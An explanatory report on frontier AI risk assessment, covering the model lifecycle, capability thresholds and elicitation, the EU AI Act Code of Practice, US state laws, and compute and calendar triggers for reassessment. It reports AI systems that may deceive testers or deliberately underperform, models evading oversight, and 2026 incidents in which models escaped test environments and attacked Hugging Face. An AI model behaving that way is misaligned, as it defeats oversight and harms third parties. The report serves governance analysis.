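# When frontier AI risk assessments must be repeated

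## How frontier models keep changing, and why a risk assessment goes out of date

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable built so far. Companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI build these models and also write risk assessments for them. A risk assessment is a written judgement of how likely and how severe a model's harms are, given its capabilities, safeguards and uses. Developers are most concerned about large-scale harms, such as help with biological or chemical weapons, attacks on computer networks, and AI systems acting outside human control. Outsiders usually read the findings in a system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards.

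A model keeps changing after its risk assessment is published. The developer trains it further, connects it to new tools, lets it compute for longer and sells it to new customers. Attackers learn how to get round its safeguards. Any of these changes may make the assessment wrong, so a careful developer sets triggers, which are events or limits chosen in advance that call for a new assessment once the event occurs or the model passes the limit. Choosing triggers well requires knowing how a model is built and exactly which claims an assessment contains.

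### From the first training run to retirement

A model's life begins with a large training run on general data, mostly text and computer code. Developers often measure such runs in effective compute, which is training computation adjusted for better algorithms. The run sets the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it produces for a given input. Along the way the developer saves versions of the model, and each saved version is a checkpoint. Early checkpoints are hard to test. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a standard test may reveal little about a model before fine-tuning, though developers can already track how well the model predicts scientific or technical text. (The Forum is an industry body. Its members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.)

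Post-training is all the training after the first large run. It includes fine-tuning on chosen examples and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards attempts that succeed. During post-training, a model learns to follow instructions, use tools, reason at length before answering and refuse dangerous requests. It can also become much more capable. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), advances in reasoning let the company improve its models more often, sometimes without a major new training run.

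A developer's own staff and systems often use a model, for instance to write code, before it is released to the public. Some dangers arise during this internal deployment or earlier. The Frontier Model Forum lists three: a model with autonomous abilities might take unexpected actions even in a controlled setting, a deceptive model could undermine the tests, and sophisticated adversaries might steal the weights of a model that would be especially dangerous in their hands.

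Developers tend to release models in steps. Red-teamers (people who attack a model to find its faults) and trusted partners get access first, sometimes while the developer is still running its own tests. General release follows, and then updates, new tools and new variants. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026 together with Claude Mythos 5.2. According to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), the two are the same underlying model, but Mythos has fewer cybersecurity and biology safeguards and Anthropic restricts who may use it. Anthropic will not retire Fable 5.2 before 9 November 2027, so for at least a year it must renew its assessment of the model if the assessment stops being accurate. Retiring a model ends its use only if the weights have stayed on the developer's servers, because anyone who has downloaded them can keep running and altering them.

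Laws divide this lifecycle in different ways, but in practice the stages overlap and repeat. A developer may sell one checkpoint while it trains a later one. It may also return to an old checkpoint and post-train it differently, or turn one set of weights into several products. Staff who use the model internally, and customers after release, find faults and produce examples that feed the next round of post-training. A model in internal use may write some of the code that trains its successor. The line between "before release" and "after release" is therefore much less clear for a model than for a product, because the same weights can be on sale in one product while they are being tested for another.

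### What an assessment asserts

Safety engineers conceive of risk as the severity of a harm combined with its likelihood, and Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, recall a distinction that goes with this: inherent risk is the level before any countermeasures, residual risk the level that remains after them. When a developer releases a model, it makes a claim about residual risk. That claim has several conditions attached, and a shorthand helps to keep them apart:

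R(v, t, c, s, u) < L

Here v is the version of the model. The letter t stands for its tools and the rest of its scaffold, meaning the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, repeated attempts or other agents to work with. Inference compute, c, is the computation a model uses while answering or acting, as opposed to while being trained. The safeguards, s, are measures that lower risk, such as refusal training, a misuse classifier, access limits or monitoring. The users, and the world in which they act, are u, and L is the level of risk that the developer will accept. Nobody can calculate R to any precision. The shorthand only makes plain that the assessors judged one combination of conditions, and that a different combination needs an argument of its own. (Some developers write that argument out as a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe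 enough for a stated use.)

Further training changes the model, and the new version may write better attack code. It may also refuse less often, because training alters the same weights that produce refusals. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025) distinguishes model-level safeguards from system-level ones, such as classifiers and user monitoring. The distinction matters for reassessment because a developer can accidentally weaken model-level safeguards while training for something else, and can switch off system-level safeguards without changing the model.

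A new scaffold, the software around a model, can matter as much as new training. PyTorchKR's *AI 현황 보고서(State of AI) 2026* (2026) describes an experiment from an annual industry survey. GLM-5.1 solved 52.5% of 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a test built on real software faults. With the same weights but different tools, context and feedback, it solved 65.5%. Its security scores also varied widely with the scaffold.

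The same applies to inference compute. Suppose a model produces a working exploit in 5% of its attempts. If the attempts are independent, a user who can pay for twenty of them, and can check each one by running it, has a probability of 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of getting at least one working exploit. An assessor who allowed the model one attempt per task would have reported a 5% success rate.

The two Claude models illustrate a change in s. If Anthropic offered Mythos 5.2 to every customer who can buy Fable 5.2, those customers would be using the same weights, but the assessment of Fable would no longer apply. Anthropic also reports that Fable 5.2 triggers about 55% fewer safeguard blocks on legitimate requests than Fable 5.1. An assessor would want to know whether more harmful requests also get through.

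A risk assessment can go out of date simply because different people gain access to the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the Firefox browser during testing, and that the company limited the model to approved security customers. Criminals could exploit flaws that a security firm could have repaired, so the claim that the model is safe enough depends partly on how OpenAI vets customers. If OpenAI loosened that vetting, the assessment would need to be reviewed even if nothing else changed.

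An assessment can also go out of date because of changes over which the developer has little control. Most tests examine one model by itself. The Frontier Model Forum warns that an adversary could combine two models, one good at ideas and the other at carrying them out, to overcome an obstacle that neither could overcome alone. A release by one company can therefore make another company's assessment wrong.

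Even L can shift. A developer may hold risk to a standard fixed at some date, or it may consider only marginal risk, which is how much its model adds to what people can already do with other models and tools. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) acknowledges that the marginal approach can allow "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk and together raise the total a great deal, though no single one crosses a threshold. A fixed standard avoids this but holds back a careful developer whose competitors ignore it. Ziosi and colleagues add that companies choose different baselines, including human performance, their own previous model and competitors' models, which makes a slow rise in total risk harder to notice.

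### Thresholds, elicitation and margins

Other industries can state L as a number. Ziosi and colleagues note that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI has no comparable record of accidents, so developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which a policy requires stronger safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum describes the usual arrangement as an "if-then" structure. If a model crosses the threshold, then the developer must decide whether the risk left after safeguards is low enough to release the model or train it further. OpenAI, for example, has two thresholds. A system that reaches "High" needs sufficient safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development.

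In an invented example of how developers use a threshold, a developer tests a model for hacking ability with 100 tasks and, on expert advice, sets the threshold at 60 tasks solved. With a plain prompt, the model solves 34. The testers then spend a week on better prompts, tools and repeated attempts, and it solves 45. This work is called elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's best performance in testing. The developer also keeps a safety margin, a gap between measured ability and the threshold that allows for error and later gains. It chooses a margin of ten points, so a score of 50 or more leads to action, and the model passes with 45. If the testers had stopped at 34, they would have believed the model was 26 points below the threshold, when it was at most 15 below.

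A ten-point margin may still be too small. If the tasks are independent samples of the skill, a score of 45 out of 100 has a standard error of about five points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between 35 and 55. A new scaffold could then add another 13 points, as one did for GLM-5.1 on software repair. The model that scored 45 would now solve 58 tasks, just short of the threshold, but one that had passed the original test with 49 would solve 62 and exceed it. Gains in software repair may not carry over to hacking, but they give a rough idea of how much an assessment can underestimate a model's abilities if the scaffold later improves.

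The Frontier Model Forum advises assessors to elicit a model's capabilities with the effort and techniques that a realistic adversary would use. Because outsiders improve those techniques quickly after a release, it also suggests leaving a margin for later gains or treating results as valid for a limited time. Not every company's policy provides for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one policy that promised to repeat assessments under certain conditions but mentioned no safety margin, confidence level or forecast, and gave it 10% on the relevant criterion. The reviewers thought the omission more serious for reasoning models, since users can often raise these models' capabilities by paying for more inference compute.

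Another limit of thresholds, which no margin can fix, is that they measure what a model can do, while the risk also depends on who is trying to do harm and how well others can defend themselves. Ziosi and colleagues criticise capability thresholds for often leaving such factors out. A developer that watches only its test scores could see no change while the risk grows.

### Three reasons to reassess

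Developers have three reasons to repeat an assessment. The model's weights may have changed. Its surroundings may have changed, meaning anything outside the weights, such as tools, inference compute, external safeguards, users, rival models or the state of defences. Or knowledge about the model may have changed, even though the model and its surroundings have not.

New knowledge can come from a better test, a new attack, or an incident in which the model did something its assessors had thought unlikely. Unlike a change to the weights or surroundings, it shows that the old claim was wrong from the start. After such a change, a developer can examine what is different since the last assessment, but if a test turns out to be faulty, the developer has to go back to every model it cleared with that test. OpenAI commits to reassessing safeguards if new evidence emerges. For cyber risk, the Frontier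 Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) recommends that developers revise their threat models (their accounts of who might attack and by what steps) as security research and incident reports come in.

Some events belong under two of these headings. For example, when a researcher discovers a jailbreak, which is a way of wording requests that gets past a model's refusals, the discovery is new knowledge about a weakness the model already had at release. Once the method circulates, more people can use it, so the model's surroundings have changed too.

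A developer's knowledge of its model's capabilities can also get worse. When models score near the maximum on a test, it stops measuring their improvement, and a model might deliberately underperform. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), written for the evaluation organisation METR, finds that abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. A developer whose tests no longer measure capabilities well has a reason to reassess even though nothing alarming has happened, because it no longer knows how far the model is from the threshold.

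### From a single test to a cycle

There was a case for testing a model only once, before release. If most of a model's ability came from one large training run, a test after that run would capture most of what mattered. The misuse that most concerned developers also required wide access. As the Frontier Model Forum observes, risks from attackers with few resources usually become serious only when a model is widely available, so developers can deal with them close to release. The argument weakens once post-training and scaffolds add large gains, and it never covered theft of the weights or a model that acts by itself inside the company.

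Official guidance moved away from relying on a single test early on. The UK government, in its first guidance on safety processes for frontier AI, warned that new capabilities and risks can appear as developers build and deploy models. At the AI Seoul Summit in 2024, sixteen companies promised to assess risk across the lifecycle, including "as appropriate, before and during training". Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?*, explains that a forecast made before training cannot replace tests during it, because the rules relating computing power and data to ability are inexact and surprises happen. *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends testing after each increase in compute, data or model size, and again between training and deployment. *A Frontier AI Risk Management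 Framework* (2025) calls for developers to keep watching after release for new techniques that make a model more dangerous.

The Frontier Model Forum describes how its members fit such work together. Assessment teams first pick out the training runs that might produce a large jump in ability. During training they follow quick indicators, such as scores on automated tests. A candidate for release then goes through one or more kinds of assessment:

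- A relative capability assessment compares the new model with one that the developer has already judged. If the new model is weaker, or similar and under the same safeguards, the earlier judgement can stand in for a new one.
- A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts regard as an obstacle to serious harm, such as guiding a novice through laboratory work.
- A threat simulation assessment acts out large parts of an attack with safe substitutes, for instance by comparing novices who have the model with novices who have only ordinary online resources.

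The Frontier Model Forum describes testing for cyber risk at three points: before the developer adds safeguards, after it adds them, and as close to deployment as possible, so that the results include gains from late post-training. It also cautions that one evaluation is rarely enough to determine whether a model has crossed a threshold.

In these accounts, an industry body describes what its members do or might do. They do not show that any company followed the whole cycle for a particular model. A relative assessment also relies on an earlier judgement, so an error about one model can carry over to its successors until somebody tests from scratch. Developers cannot yet save much labour by testing one checkpoint and extending the result to the next. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some companies are trying this, with automated checks on the later changes, but it calls the techniques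 unreliable for now.

How often a developer can repeat a risk assessment depends partly on the time and resources it takes. The Frontier Model Forum estimates that automated comparisons take days, and that a bottleneck assessment near a threshold takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first findings raise questions. Threat simulations take so many resources that running one for every model may be impossible. A developer that assesses rarely will miss changes between assessments, and people will use the changed model on the basis of an assessment of an older one. But a developer that updates its model every two weeks, and wants a two-week expert study each time, will never finish one study before the next is due. It will probably fall back on automated tests, which often give only a partial view of what a model can do. OpenAI uses automated tests for frequent updates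 and less frequent expert "deep dives" to check that those tests still measure the right things. The longer the gap between deep dives, the longer an automated test that has stopped measuring the right thing will go on producing reassuring scores.

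## Which laws and codes require a new assessment

Developers began repeating risk assessments voluntarily, but legislators have since made parts of the practice compulsory. The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since 2 August 2025, and California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 introduces audits from 2028. The European rules specify in some detail which changes require reassessment and how soon the developer must act. The American laws mostly cover disclosure and leave more of those decisions to the developer.

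One way to compare the laws and codes is to ask whether each would require a new assessment in the following case. A developer assesses a model and releases it as a chatbot. Six weeks later, without retraining the model, the developer lets it browse the web and run code. In the shorthand R(v, t, c, s, u), only t, the tools, has changed.

### The AI Act and its Code of Practice

The AI Act places its heaviest duties on providers of models "with systemic risk". A provider is the company that develops a model, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. Systemic risk is, roughly, the risk of large-scale harm that only the most capable models could cause. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations carries this risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of these models must evaluate them, assess and reduce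 their systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

A model can cross the threshold of 10²⁵ operations long after its first training run. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a provider below the threshold should therefore keep counting operations throughout the model's life. If the first run took 9 × 10²⁴ operations and later reinforcement learning adds 2 × 10²⁴, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, and the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. A provider that has persuaded the Commission that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk must notify it again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

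The Act does not list the events that reopen an assessment. Those are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission. The relevant part appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the Code is voluntary. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, and reports that X signed only the safety and security chapter and Meta did not sign. A company that does not sign must still comply with the Act. The Commission expects it to explain how it complies, for instance by comparing its own measures with those in the Code, and warns that it may receive more requests for information.

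Signatories commit to two levels of reassessment. The first is light evaluations, such as automated tests, run throughout the model's life. Each signatory sets its own trigger points for these evaluations, which may be based on time, training compute, stage of development, user access, inference compute or affordances (a model's tools and other means of acting). It must justify its choice in its Framework, the document that describes how it manages systemic risk. If the light evaluations, an incident or monitoring after release give cause for concern, the signatory must widen or deepen the assessment, or carry out a full one.

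A full assessment means identifying the risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. If they are not, the signatory adds safeguards and starts again. The signatory completes a full assessment before the model first goes on the market and records the results in a Model Report for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. In the report, the signatory must justify why the risk is acceptable and set out the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would fail. For example, a signatory might write that its argument holds only while the model cannot run code. Giving the model that ability would then trigger a new assessment, and the AI Office could hold the signatory to it.

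After release, a signatory has to repeat the full process and update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. It can skip any parts of the old work that are still sound. The Code gives these examples of grounds:

- One of the conditions that the provider listed in the report has come about.
- The model's capabilities, affordances or propensities (its tendencies to behave in certain ways) have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further post-training, additional tools or more inference compute.
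- People use the model, or build it into other systems, in materially different ways.
- A serious incident or a near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- Something has cast serious doubt on the earlier tests, or methods of testing have improved materially.

A provider may have to reassess because of another company's accident. In July 2026, two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Any signatory with a similar model then had to ask whether its own justification still held.

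The deadline depends on what prompted the update.

| What has happened | What the signatory owes | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A deliberate change, offered on the market, undermines the justification | Full assessment and updated Model Report | Before the change becomes available |
| The signatory discovers other grounds for an update | The same | Within a reasonable time |
| Nothing in particular, but the model is among the signatory's most capable on the market | Updated Model Report based on a full assessment | At least every six months |
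| The signatory has confirmed an update | Access for the AI Office | Five business days; up to 15 more if it acts in good faith and sends an interim report |
| A model has contributed to a serious incident | First incident report | Two days for critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| Nothing in particular, or earlier doubts about the Framework | Review of the Framework | Every 12 months, or sooner if the doubts are reasonable |

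A signatory can skip the six-month update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed, if it will stop being the provider's most capable model in less than a month, or if it counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with a model already assessed. The requirement also covers only a provider's most capable models. If Anthropic releases a much more capable model than Claude Fable 5.2, the six-month updates for Fable could stop while customers are still using it, leaving only the event-based grounds for an update.

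In the browsing case, the Code probably requires a new assessment. Its examples include additional tools, and because the developer is making the change deliberately, it must finish the reassessment before it switches the tools on. The only way to avoid this is if the original justification already covered the tools, which it may have done, since signatories are supposed to consider the software that others may foreseeably put around a model. A developer that plans to add a browser six weeks after release could therefore save work by testing the model with one before release. If it instead decides that the tools are immaterial, it must revisit the question about four and a half months later, when the six-month update is due. It could not then claim that the model's affordances had not changed, so it would need one of the other two exceptions.

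### When a changed model is still the same model

These duties apply to "a model", so it matters whether a later version counts as a new one. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model's lifecycle begins at the start of the large training run, and everything the provider does to it afterwards, before or after release, belongs to the same model. A provider that post-trains a model for a year still has one model, so its duty to assess the risks continues throughout and it cannot treat the old assessment as closed. *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025), a summary by the law firm Orrick, likewise concludes that the original provider never creates a new model by fine-tuning, however much compute it uses.

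Other companies also modify models. According to the guidelines, a company that does so becomes the provider of the modified model only if it has significantly changed the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication of this, the Commission compares the training compute of the modification, M, with that of the original model, C. The modifier becomes a provider if

M > C / 3

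For a model trained with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is a third of that, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes this model with 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the original compute, is well below the threshold.

If a modifier neither knows nor can estimate the training compute of a model with systemic risk, the Commission sets the limit at a third of 10²⁵ operations, which is again 3.3 × 10²⁴. Oddly, whether someone who modifies a larger model becomes a provider can then depend on whether they know or can estimate its training compute. If the developer trained the original with 5 × 10²⁶ operations, a modifier who knows this has a limit of about 1.7 × 10²⁶, while one who neither knows nor can estimate it has a limit fifty times lower. If each uses 10²⁵ operations for fine-tuning, which is 2% of the original compute, only the second becomes a provider.

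If a company generates 100 private synthetic examples and trains on the best ten, the compute for all 100 counts toward the threshold, but compute for evaluations and failed experiments does not. The Commission accepts estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so a modifier that reports 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations in good faith may have used 3.6 × 10²⁴ and exceeded the threshold.

A company that crosses the compute threshold by modifying a systemic-risk model must notify the Commission and take on the duties of a systemic-risk provider. The Commission expects this only "in exceptional circumstances", and according to its guidelines, few modifications currently come close to the threshold. But compute is a poor indicator of how a modification affects risk. Someone who downloads a model's weights and trains it to stop refusing harmful requests may make it far more dangerous with a tiny fraction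 of the original compute. The compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could still apply its broader test of whether a modification significantly changes systemic risk. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

If a customer, rather than the developer, had added the browser and the code interpreter, M would be zero, so the customer would not become the model's provider under the compute rule. The original provider would have to notice the new use through its monitoring and decide whether that use undermined the Model Report.

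### California, New York and Illinois

SB 53 covers frontier models, which it defines as foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting those used in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Its main duties apply to large frontier developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million. The law addresses "catastrophic" risk, meaning the risk that a frontier model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

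The duty closest to reassessment is that a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys "a new frontier model, or a substantially modified version of an existing frontier model". A large developer's report must summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The legislature did not define "substantially modified", but each large developer must publish and follow a framework that explains how it determines when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The developer must review that framework at least once a year.

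The law also covers models that developers use internally. The framework must describe how the developer reviews its assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", and how it manages the risk that a model used internally will evade oversight. The developer also sends California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes. These summaries keep the state informed about a stage that outsiders rarely see, but they cover only assessments that the developer chose to make.

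Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, reported that industry lobbying had weakened California's SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law, which the company had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

It is unclear whether the browsing case falls under SB 53. The developer can argue that it modified only the product, not the model, because the weights are the same. But a model that can run code may pose a very different risk, and the law is about risk. The developer's published framework should settle this. If the framework treats new tools as a substantial modification, the developer must publish a new report by the day it switches them on. If the framework covers only changes to the weights, the developer can probably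 add the tools without a new report.

New York's legislators amended the RAISE Act in 2026 to follow California's law closely, including its test of whether a model is new or substantially modified. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, while California usually allows 15 days. In the browsing case, the developer would have no obligations under New York's law if it added the tools in December 2026, but from January 2027 it would face the same uncertainty as in California.

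The audits under Illinois's SB 315 could eventually make such frameworks easier to enforce. If auditors check developers against their own frameworks, they should notice when a developer has skipped a reassessment it promised, though a developer that promised very little would still pass.

### How OpenAI wrote the duties down

A developer that operates in both California and the EU has to turn these texts into rules for its own staff. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is its framework under SB 53 and the public summary of the framework it keeps under the EU Code. OpenAI also has a voluntary policy, the Preparedness Framework.

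OpenAI's wording is looser than the Code's in several places. Signatories of the Code commit to running light evaluations at trigger points, while OpenAI writes that it "may from time to time" run them. The Code calls for an updated Model Report every six months unless an exception applies, whereas OpenAI commits to deciding every six months whether an update is necessary. Under the Code, a provider can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances have not changed. OpenAI considers an update unnecessary if capabilities "have not materially changed", and does not mention propensities or affordances. A model that had gained a browser but scored the same on its tests could therefore need an update under the Code but not under OpenAI's wording.

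OpenAI commits to updating a report when further post-training materially changes a model's capabilities, when new uses or integrations materially increase risk, or after a serious incident. Its public summary leaves out the Code's rule that a deliberate change must wait for the reassessment. The full framework sent to the AI Office may be stricter, and signing the Code commits OpenAI to the Code's own terms in any case.

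The document has a more obvious omission under California law. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they determine that a model has been substantially modified, and OpenAI never does. Its rules on updating Model Reports apply only to models "subject to the EU AI Act". The closest it comes to a general criterion is in the passage on light evaluations, which lists an updated model, or a reason to think that the risk profile has materially changed, as possible occasions for testing. Readers in California therefore cannot tell from the document whether the browsing case calls for a new report.

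### Who decides what is material

Words such as "materially", "substantially" and "reasonable grounds" let the developer, which usually has a launch date to meet, make the first decision about whether a change requires a new assessment. A provider that concludes that a change matters sends the AI Office an updated report, but one that concludes it doesn't matter can wait until the next periodic update, so the decisions that should worry a regulator are the hardest to see. The differences between the Code and OpenAI's framework suggest how a company can use this discretion without openly breaking a rule. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) describes an open letter in which civil-society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament object that the most demanding obligations depend on what providers declare about themselves. They want the EU to build the capacity to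 verify those declarations, including figures for compute and evaluation results.

Defenders of the open wording can answer that fixed limits go out of date quickly, and the 10²⁵ training-compute threshold supports their point. The chairs of the group that drafted the Code's safety chapter say, in a statement the Future of Life Institute publishes with the text, that the threshold covered only a handful of models when the Act passed. They cite estimates that hundreds of models will cross it within a few years, whereas they had drafted the chapter for about five to fifteen providers. A fixed limit can also miss important cases. The browsing case involves no training compute, so no limit on training compute would catch it.

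This is a good argument against relying on compute alone, but a weaker one against other fixed rules. A six-month deadline may be too long if models improve faster, but it does not stop working the way a compute threshold does. A short list of events, such as new tools or a large increase in inference compute, would also not go out of date soon if each event required only a written decision and the developer judged how serious the change was. The AI Office would then see decisions not to update as well as the updates. The Code comes closest to this where it requires providers to list in advance the conditions that would invalidate their own justification. The effect of that requirement depends on how specific the lists are, which outsiders may be unable to check because the AI Office can receive Model Reports through a confidential channel.

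### Enforcement up to December 2026

The Commission gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

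The AI Office made its first formal requests for information by letter. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some questions concerned safety, outside evaluation and the monitoring of models already on the market. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

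On 6 November the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their agents had escaped from test environments. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), Commissioner Henna Virkkunen confirmed that the companies had reported incidents, but said that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. A provider that does not know this cannot reassess in time, whatever its framework requires. Uuk notes that the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their risk assessments after the incidents, the first known time it has pressed them specifically about reassessment.

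By early December the Commission had still not opened a formal case. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cites unnamed sources who expected it to open proceedings that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

California's attorney general announced a formal investigation into the Hugging Face attack in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September, according to his office's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). Between those dates, Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. The attorney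 general sued in November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* describes claims of public nuisance and unfair competition. OpenAI replied that the suit singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory had identified. None of the claims that CBS News describes depends on whether OpenAI should have treated a model as substantially modified, so the case may not settle what that phrase means.

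The European cases may depend on whether the Act applies to such incidents at all. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers disagreed about this. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research and development before they reach the market, and at least one of the models in the Hugging Face attack was unreleased. But the Commission's guidelines start a model's lifecycle at its first large training run, well before any sale. Bloomberg's sources suggested that the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

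## Setting triggers by training compute and elapsed time

The laws leave most of the choice of triggers to developers. Under the first triggers developers chose, they would repeat their tests after a set amount of additional training or a set number of months. Such triggers are easy to schedule, and nobody has to decide beforehand whether a model has become more dangerous. Anthropic later doubled its interval and then dropped its compute trigger. It explained its reasons for these changes, so its policy is an unusually full record of how such triggers work in practice.

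### Calculating effective compute

Effective compute adjusts training computation for better methods. To calculate it, the developer takes each block of training, multiplies its computation by its efficiency relative to some baseline method, and adds up the results:

E = C₁e₁ + C₂e₂ + …

C is the computation in a block, and e is the number of units of baseline training that one unit of it is worth. Suppose a developer has trained and assessed a model with 1.0 unit of compute, and treats that training as the baseline. It then trains the model further with 0.8 units, using a method 1.5 times as efficient. Effective compute is now

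1.0 × 1 + 0.8 × 1.5 = 2.2

or 2.2 times what it was at the last assessment. A trigger at 2x calls for a new assessment, and a trigger at 4x does not. To reach 4x, the developer would have to spend 2.0 units on the further training instead of 0.8. A rule that counts only raw operations, as the EU's does, would put the model at 1.8 times its old figure, below both triggers.

The answer depends heavily on e. If the new method were only 1.2 times as efficient, the total would be 1.96, and a developer with a 2x trigger could skip the test. Developers cannot measure e directly, so they estimate it from performance. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (2023) defined effective compute as roughly the compute it would have taken to train a model without any improvements in technique. It proposed tracking this with measures such as cross-entropy loss, which shows how badly a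 model predicts text it has not seen. If a new model predicts as well as the old method would have with four times the old model's compute, it counts as a 4x increase.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has a similar definition based on scaling laws (observed patterns linking a model's size, data and compute to its performance). The company roughly estimates that a 6x increase in effective compute corresponds to a model 2 to 2.5 times as large. The upper figure makes sense if the developer increases the data in proportion to the model's size, because training compute is roughly proportional to size times data, and 2.45 × 2.45 is about 6.

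An outsider can hardly repeat this calculation, because it requires private test results and a record of how older methods scaled. The figure is uncertain even inside the company. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) describes the measurement as an open research question. The company planned to combine weighted results from several datasets, in areas such as coding and science, and different weights would produce a different figure for the same model.

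### The first numerical triggers

In September 2023, Anthropic committed to testing its models for dangerous capabilities after every 4x increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning and tools. In December 2023, OpenAI promised in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* to test as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including whenever effective compute more than doubled or researchers made a major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024 (Dragan, King and Dafoe, *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, 2024). It was "aiming" to test after every 6x increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

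| Policy | Compute trigger | Calendar trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, September 2023 | 4x | 3 months |
| OpenAI, December 2023 | More than 2x, or a major algorithmic breakthrough | No fixed interval for tests, but monthly internal reports |
| Google DeepMind, May 2024 | 6x | 3 months of fine-tuning |
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4x | 6 months of accumulated post-training gains |

How early the tests give warning matters more than the size of the multiple. Anthropic aimed to design its tests so that a model would trigger them while its effective compute was still 6x below the level of real concern. In the worst case, a model just misses triggering the tests in one round, and its effective compute grows 4x before the next. It would then need to grow by another factor of 6/4, or 1.5, to reach the level of real concern. In general, if the buffer is a factor of b and tests are repeated every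 k-fold increase in effective compute, the remaining margin is a factor of b/k.

Google DeepMind's testing interval was 6x, and it promised that its tests would give warning at least 6x before a critical level. In the worst case this leaves a factor of 6/6, or 1, which is no margin, so the model could reach the critical level just as the next round of tests fell due. Anthropic deliberately left a margin of 1.5 so that it could continue training safely while its testers worked.

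### Converting multiples into months

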